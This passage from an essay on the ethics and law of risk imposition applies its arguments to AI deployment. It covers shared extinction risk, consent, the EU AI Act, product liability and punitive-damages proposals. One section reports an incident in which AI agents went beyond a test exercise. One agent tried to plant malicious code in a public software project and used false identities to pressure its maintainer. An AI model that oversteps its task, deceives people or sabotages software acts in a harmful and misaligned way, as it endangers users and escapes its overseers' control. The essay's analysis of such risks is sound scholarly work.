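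The fairness argument is the legal counterpart of the view that a risk can wrong someone without harming her, and it has the advantage of not requiring Buckley to find a loss. The weak point is money. Among the remedies that Adar and Perry list are risk-based damages. Suppose a drunk driver exposes 1,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each can claim $142, the US transport department's price for a risk of that size. He owes $142,000. That is already the whole expected cost of the deaths he might cause, since on average he kills a hundredth of a person:

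1,000 × 1/100,000 × $14,200,000 = $142,000

If a drunk driver has to pay every pedestrian for the risk and also pay full damages whenever someone dies, he pays twice on average. To avoid this, a court would have to limit the dead pedestrian's family to the $142 awarded for the risk, which is absurd, or take back what it gave the other 999. The other remedies, such as an order to stop driving drunk or a nominal award of a dollar to mark the wrong, avoid this problem because they aren't meant to measure what the pedestrians lost.

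## What each view implies for deploying AI systems

A drunk driver endangers people near the road, but a company that releases a powerful AI system may endanger people everywhere, including many who will never use it. Suppose a developer is about to release a system that gives each of the 8 billion people alive a one in a million chance of dying because of it, and nobody outside the company has agreed to this. That probability is invented, and some people would consider it far too low. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) judges the current risk that AI will wipe out humanity to be well into double-digit percentages.

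Philosophers who write about risk harm mostly discuss guns, traps and cars, although Maheshwari and Nyholm apply their domination account to self-driving cars. The implications of the other views for AI developers are inferences, and defenders of those views might dispute some of them.

### Independent risks and a shared one

The one in a million chance could arise in two ways. In the independent version, doctors everywhere rely on the system, and it makes a fatal mistake for roughly one person in a million. Whether it kills you does not depend on whether it kills your neighbour. In the shared version, there is a one in a million chance that the system escapes human control and kills everybody, and otherwise it kills nobody.

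| | Independent version | Shared version |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely number of deaths | About 8,000 | 0 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |

The number of deaths in the independent version has a standard deviation of about 89 (the square root of 8,000), so it will almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300.

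Each person faces the same danger in both versions, so if being at risk is itself a harm, and its size depends only on how much danger the person is in, the developer harms 8 billion people either way. On the expected-welfare measure, someone with forty years left to live loses forty millionths of a year, or about 21 minutes. Across 8 billion such people, the total is 320,000 years, or forty years for each of 8,000 people. The sum of these small harms is therefore the expected number of deaths, expressed in years of life.

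An ex post theorist says that the independent version harms about 8,000 people, not counting their families, and that the shared version will almost certainly harm no one. Before the release, though, she can still judge the shared version by the harm it might do, and the expected number of deaths is the same for both versions.

Something like the shared version has happened once. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists were not quite certain that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the three who looked into it still wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and we now know that ignition was impossible. If a risk relative to the evidence is a harm, the project harmed more than two billion people that morning, almost none of whom had heard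 of it. If only an objective risk is a harm, the possibility of ignition harmed none of them, because there was no real danger of it, though the fallout is a separate question. It is hard to believe that the project harmed two billion people in this way, and much easier to believe that the physicists owed everyone else more certainty than they had.

On the dignity account, the number of people harmed depends on how the developer regards them. A developer who only wants to sell software isn't aiming at harm, so Placani's main argument doesn't apply, but Lazar's test of disrespect does. Suppose the developer expects a profit of $10 billion and has no other reason to go ahead. By releasing the system, it shows that it values each life at no more than:

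$10,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = $1,250,000

That is less than a tenth of the $14.2 million the US transport department uses. But this test relies on the developer's own estimate of the danger. A company that had convinced itself that the risk was one in a billion would look a thousand times more respectful, much as Allie looked better for mistaking a scream for a bushbaby.

Each person's risk is half of the 1 in 500,000 used as a threshold for low-risk roulette. On the view that only risks above a threshold infringe rights, the developer could therefore release either version without infringing anyone's rights, even though one of them will kill thousands of people.

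Häggström does the same multiplication for GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release when he wrote, and comments that 8,000 deaths is "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Still, he won't condemn a release on this calculation alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss leads to well-known puzzles such as Pascal's wager. This is a good reason to be cautious about the calculation in the shared version, but it doesn't apply to the independent version, where roughly 8,000 people will die.

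The two versions also differ on Broome's sealed-box test. In the independent version, the box would hold about 8,000 names, and no sum of money would persuade those people to agree to go ahead. In the shared version, the box would almost certainly be empty, so everybody could agree. If the test is whether the winners can compensate the losers ex post, the shared version almost certainly passes and the independent version fails. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than 8,000 separate deaths will think this ranking is backwards.

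### Asking eight billion people

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who asks to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would say no, but the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked hardly anyone for permission to risk their lives.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which result from a person's own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside them. In these terms, a professional who uses an AI system takes a risk, while the people affected by its output face a danger. Many of them never had a choice, and they can hardly avoid the danger once the institutions around them have adopted AI.

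The effect of consent depends on the view. Finkelstein could say that people who knowingly accept the risk suffer no harm, because the release doesn't frustrate their preferences. On the expected-welfare view they are still worse off, since agreeing to a danger doesn't reduce it, though they may have lost their right to complain. Consent would also remove any insult to their dignity. For an ex post theorist, consent affects whether the developer wronged someone but not whether the system harmed her.

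It is unclear what consent could mean for 8 billion people. Häggström discusses informed consent in medicine, where a patient can refuse. If everyone affected by a project could veto it, no large engineering project would go ahead. Hansson has objected that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks we have no such consent at present.

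A vote would satisfy some of these views better than others. If you have a right not to have your life endangered for profit, your fellow citizens can't normally waive it for you, just as two other housemates couldn't vote to let Shooter play roulette with Target. A vote would better answer Maheshwari and Nyholm, who object to someone having unaccountable power over others. People who lost a fair vote would at least have had a say, and they could vote again. But the vote would have to include the people at risk, and an American election would include only citizens of a country with about 4 per cent of the world's population.

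*The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to respect for people's moral agency to argue for a broader role for communities than voting: they should help to design, govern and oversee AI systems. This would largely answer the complaint about domination. But it wouldn't make a system any safer, and a community that took part in every decision could still approve the release that kills 8,000 people.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life in human rights treaties that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. This approach avoids the veto problem, because governments can reduce a danger without asking everybody's permission. Target's right was against Shooter, but here people have a claim against the state, which has to constrain the developer on their behalf.

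### Benefits, repeated releases and future people

The example so far has left out benefits, which most AI systems have. Suppose the medical system also lowers each person's chance of dying of disease by two in a million. Everyone's overall chance of dying has gone down, so on the expected-welfare view the developer harms nobody, just as the surgeon didn't harm his unconscious patient. An ex post theorist would say that the version with independent risks harms the 8,000 people it kills and benefits about 16,000 others, and she would still have to decide whether the benefits justify the deaths.

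In practice the benefits would be uneven. A farmer who never sees a doctor would get nothing from the medical system, but if the risk were a single shared catastrophe, he would be as exposed to it as everyone else. On the expected-welfare view, the developer harms the farmer but not a patient in a city hospital. On Hansson's view that people should share in a fair system of risk-taking, the developer would have to make sure the farmer got some of the benefits, however large the total.

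The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and he puts his own at 2 per cent. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might save humanity from other threats. That would at least benefit the people who bear the risk, unlike the developer's profit.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, since other companies and later models would then be entitled to the same allowance. With a 2 per cent risk each time, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in 35 releases is:

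1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

If the first 34 releases turn out well, then on the ex post view none of them harmed anybody. But that record would be poor evidence that the releases were acceptable, because only survivors could look back on it.

The shared version also threatens people who don't exist yet. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, on conservative assumptions. Counting them raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion:

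10¹⁶ × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000,000,000

Häggström sympathizes with this argument but now considers it an impractical detour, because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

It is also doubtful that the loss of these 10 billion lives would be a harm. On the counterfactual account, a risk that someone will never exist is hardly a risk of harm to her, because a person who never exists isn't badly off. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, people born in 2100 will have lost nothing from the risk either. On views that treat risk as a harm, the number of people harmed is therefore 8 billion, not 10¹⁶. If extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves, the explanation has to be something other than harm, such as the value of the future lives that would be lost.

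Future people would matter more on Oberdiek's account if the system took control of the world without killing everybody, because people would still be born afterwards and might have very little say in how they lived. They would have lost their options outright in that case, but they would have lost none in the far likelier case that the system stayed under control.

### The code that a maintainer refused

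A recent near miss is harder to analyse than these examples. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some of the usual safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), in 10 of the 122 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, as Scientific American also reported.

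AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It cautions that the conditions were unusual and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

For the people who used the software, this was close to a pure risk. They were unharmed, and presumably most of them didn't know about it. On the ex post view, the agent did not harm them, though other losses can still count, such as the maintainer's time and the work of removing what the agent had left behind. The maintainer faced more than a pure risk, since being the target of a deception is unpleasant even when you see through it.

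Someone who thinks risk is a harm would say the users were worse off for a few days, but it is hard to say by how much. The malicious code never entered the project, so no user was in danger from it. They faced a chance that the maintainer would approve the code, and then a chance that the approved code would affect them. If each stage is a separate harm, we get the same regress as when Threatener tossed a coin twice.

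The size of the risk also depends on whose evidence we use. AISI had judged that internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The users were in very little danger on the evidence AISI was relying on, but in more danger on the evidence it could have gathered. Someone who knew how carefully this maintainer checked code might have put the danger near zero. These estimates matter a great deal for whether AISI took enough care, but it is odd to think that how well the users' lives were going depends on which one we choose.

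Bowen's Safety Condition gives a clearer answer. If the maintainer had been tired or in a hurry, the agent might have succeeded, so there seems to be a close possible world in which the users were harmed. So they may have had a right that AISI not run the test that way, depending on how bad the harm would have been. Unless an AI agent can owe people duties, that right would have to be against AISI or perhaps the developer.

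The dignity account gives weaker grounds for saying that AISI harmed the software's users. The harm Placani describes requires someone to deny that you are their moral equal, and AISI's staff were trying to find dangers before they reached the public. Such tests also protect those users, which counts in AISI's favour on both the dignity and expected-welfare views. On the domination account, it matters that AISI told the people affected, published what had happened and said it intended to arrange an outside review. A company that ran the same test and kept quiet would have put the users at the same risk without having to answer for it.

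### Law that applies before anyone is hurt

The European Union has one law, the AI Act, that addresses AI risks before they lead to injury, and another that compensates people afterwards. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act therefore treats harm as something that might happen, not as something that everyone exposed to the risk has already suffered. The definition doesn't require multiplying probability by severity, so it doesn't by itself settle whether 8,000 near-certain deaths are a greater risk than a one in a million chance of extinction.

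Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU AI Act as essentially a product safety law. The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from largely unregulated to prohibited, and its requirements get stricter as the risk rises. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. The requirements cover areas such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider that neglects them breaks the law even if its system never injures anybody.

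As with injunctions, both sides of the debate about risk harm can support rules like these.

The Act uses a narrower idea for things that have already gone wrong. A "serious incident" must lead to an actual result, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a system on the European market behaved like AISI's agent and a maintainer refused its code, that would probably not qualify. The one exception is a breach of an obligation under EU law that protects fundamental rights, which counts whether or not anybody ends up worse off. This is close to the idea that someone can wrong you without harming you.

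The Act also defines informed consent, but only for people who take part in testing a system in real-world conditions. It protects the rest of the public by imposing duties on providers, but does not require people's consent to the risk that remains.

### Law that requires damage

The other law is the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that a correction moved this date one day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones.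 This could matter for AI systems, which developers update often.

Claimants must prove damage. The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property (except the product itself and things used only for work), and loss of data not used professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone whose fear of an AI system made her ill might have a claim, but ordinary worry would not be enough. The Directive doesn't cover exposure to a risk, and member states can't add that under this regime, though they can compensate people under other parts of their law.

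Danger matters in deciding whether a product is defective, because the test is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of an AI model are more alike than most manufactured goods, so proof that one copy is defective might well count against the others. But that would help only people who had suffered damage.

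In the independent version of the example, about 450 of the 8,000 deaths would be in the EU if they were spread evenly across the world's population. Those families could claim compensation, but about five million people die in the EU every year, so it would be difficult to show which deaths the system had caused. The Directive helps a little, because if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume that the defect caused the death once the family shows that this is likely. The developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

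In the version where everyone shares the risk, the developer never pays compensation, because without a catastrophe nobody has suffered damage, and a catastrophe would leave no survivors to bring a claim.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to close this gap in American law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that a court could not enforce payment. Extinction is the extreme case, but much smaller harms can also be uninsurable. Weil argues in *Noema* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might do.

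Another weakness of ordinary negligence law is that a claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution the company failed to take. Weil says that under current American law, not building the system doesn't count as such a precaution. He would therefore make developers strictly liable, so that claimants wouldn't have to prove negligence.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes dealing with uninsurable risks through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a harm that a court can deal with, and the accident is related to a possible catastrophe, the company would pay extra for having risked that catastrophe. The aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

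The shared version shows what this could involve, though the figures are not Weil's. At $14.2 million per life, the expected loss is:

8,000 × $14,200,000 = $113.6 billion

If the developer expects ten smaller accidents related to the catastrophe, it would have to pay an extra $11.36 billion in punitive damages for each. If it expects only a one in ten chance of a single such accident, the punitive damages would have to be $1.136 trillion, which is more than most companies could pay. So the proposal would work poorly if developers expected few smaller accidents, as Weil accepts.

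He also worries that companies would work hard to eliminate the small accidents while doing little about the catastrophe. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

Punitive damages for unrealised risks would make a developer pay for the danger it created, but they wouldn't compensate people for having been exposed to it. The money would go to the few people injured in a smaller accident, although everybody was in danger. An ex post theorist could accept this, because the payment is meant to deter the developer. Weil concedes that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from unrealised risks, and that courts now award them only for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change.

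In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls the accidents in his proposal "near miss" cases, but they still require someone to suffer a loss. If the malicious code had got into the project and damaged a few computers, their owners could have sued, and a court could have added punitive damages. Because the maintainer refused the code, the software's users had no damage to sue over, and the proposal would probably not have made anyone pay for endangering them.

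Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. Developers would then have to satisfy an insurer before release, which makes this part of the proposal more like the AI Act. But insurers pay only what courts can order, so they would have little financial reason to worry about extinction.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He thinks liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers endanger others without bearing the cost. He was still defending liability as central to AI governance in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February of this year.

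A government could instead charge the developer for the risk before the release. At the transport department's rate, the charge would be $14.20 per person, or $113.6 billion in all. In the independent version, the developer would pay for both the risk and the deaths, like the drunk driver. In the shared version, it would pay only for the risk, because no court would survive to make it pay for the deaths.

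The government could collect the money as a tax without anyone having to claim that 8 billion people had each lost $14.20. But it would need to know the probability of the catastrophe, and Häggström says there are no reliable estimates for new AI models. A tax based on a probability of one in a million would be 20,000 times too low if the true probability were 2 per cent.
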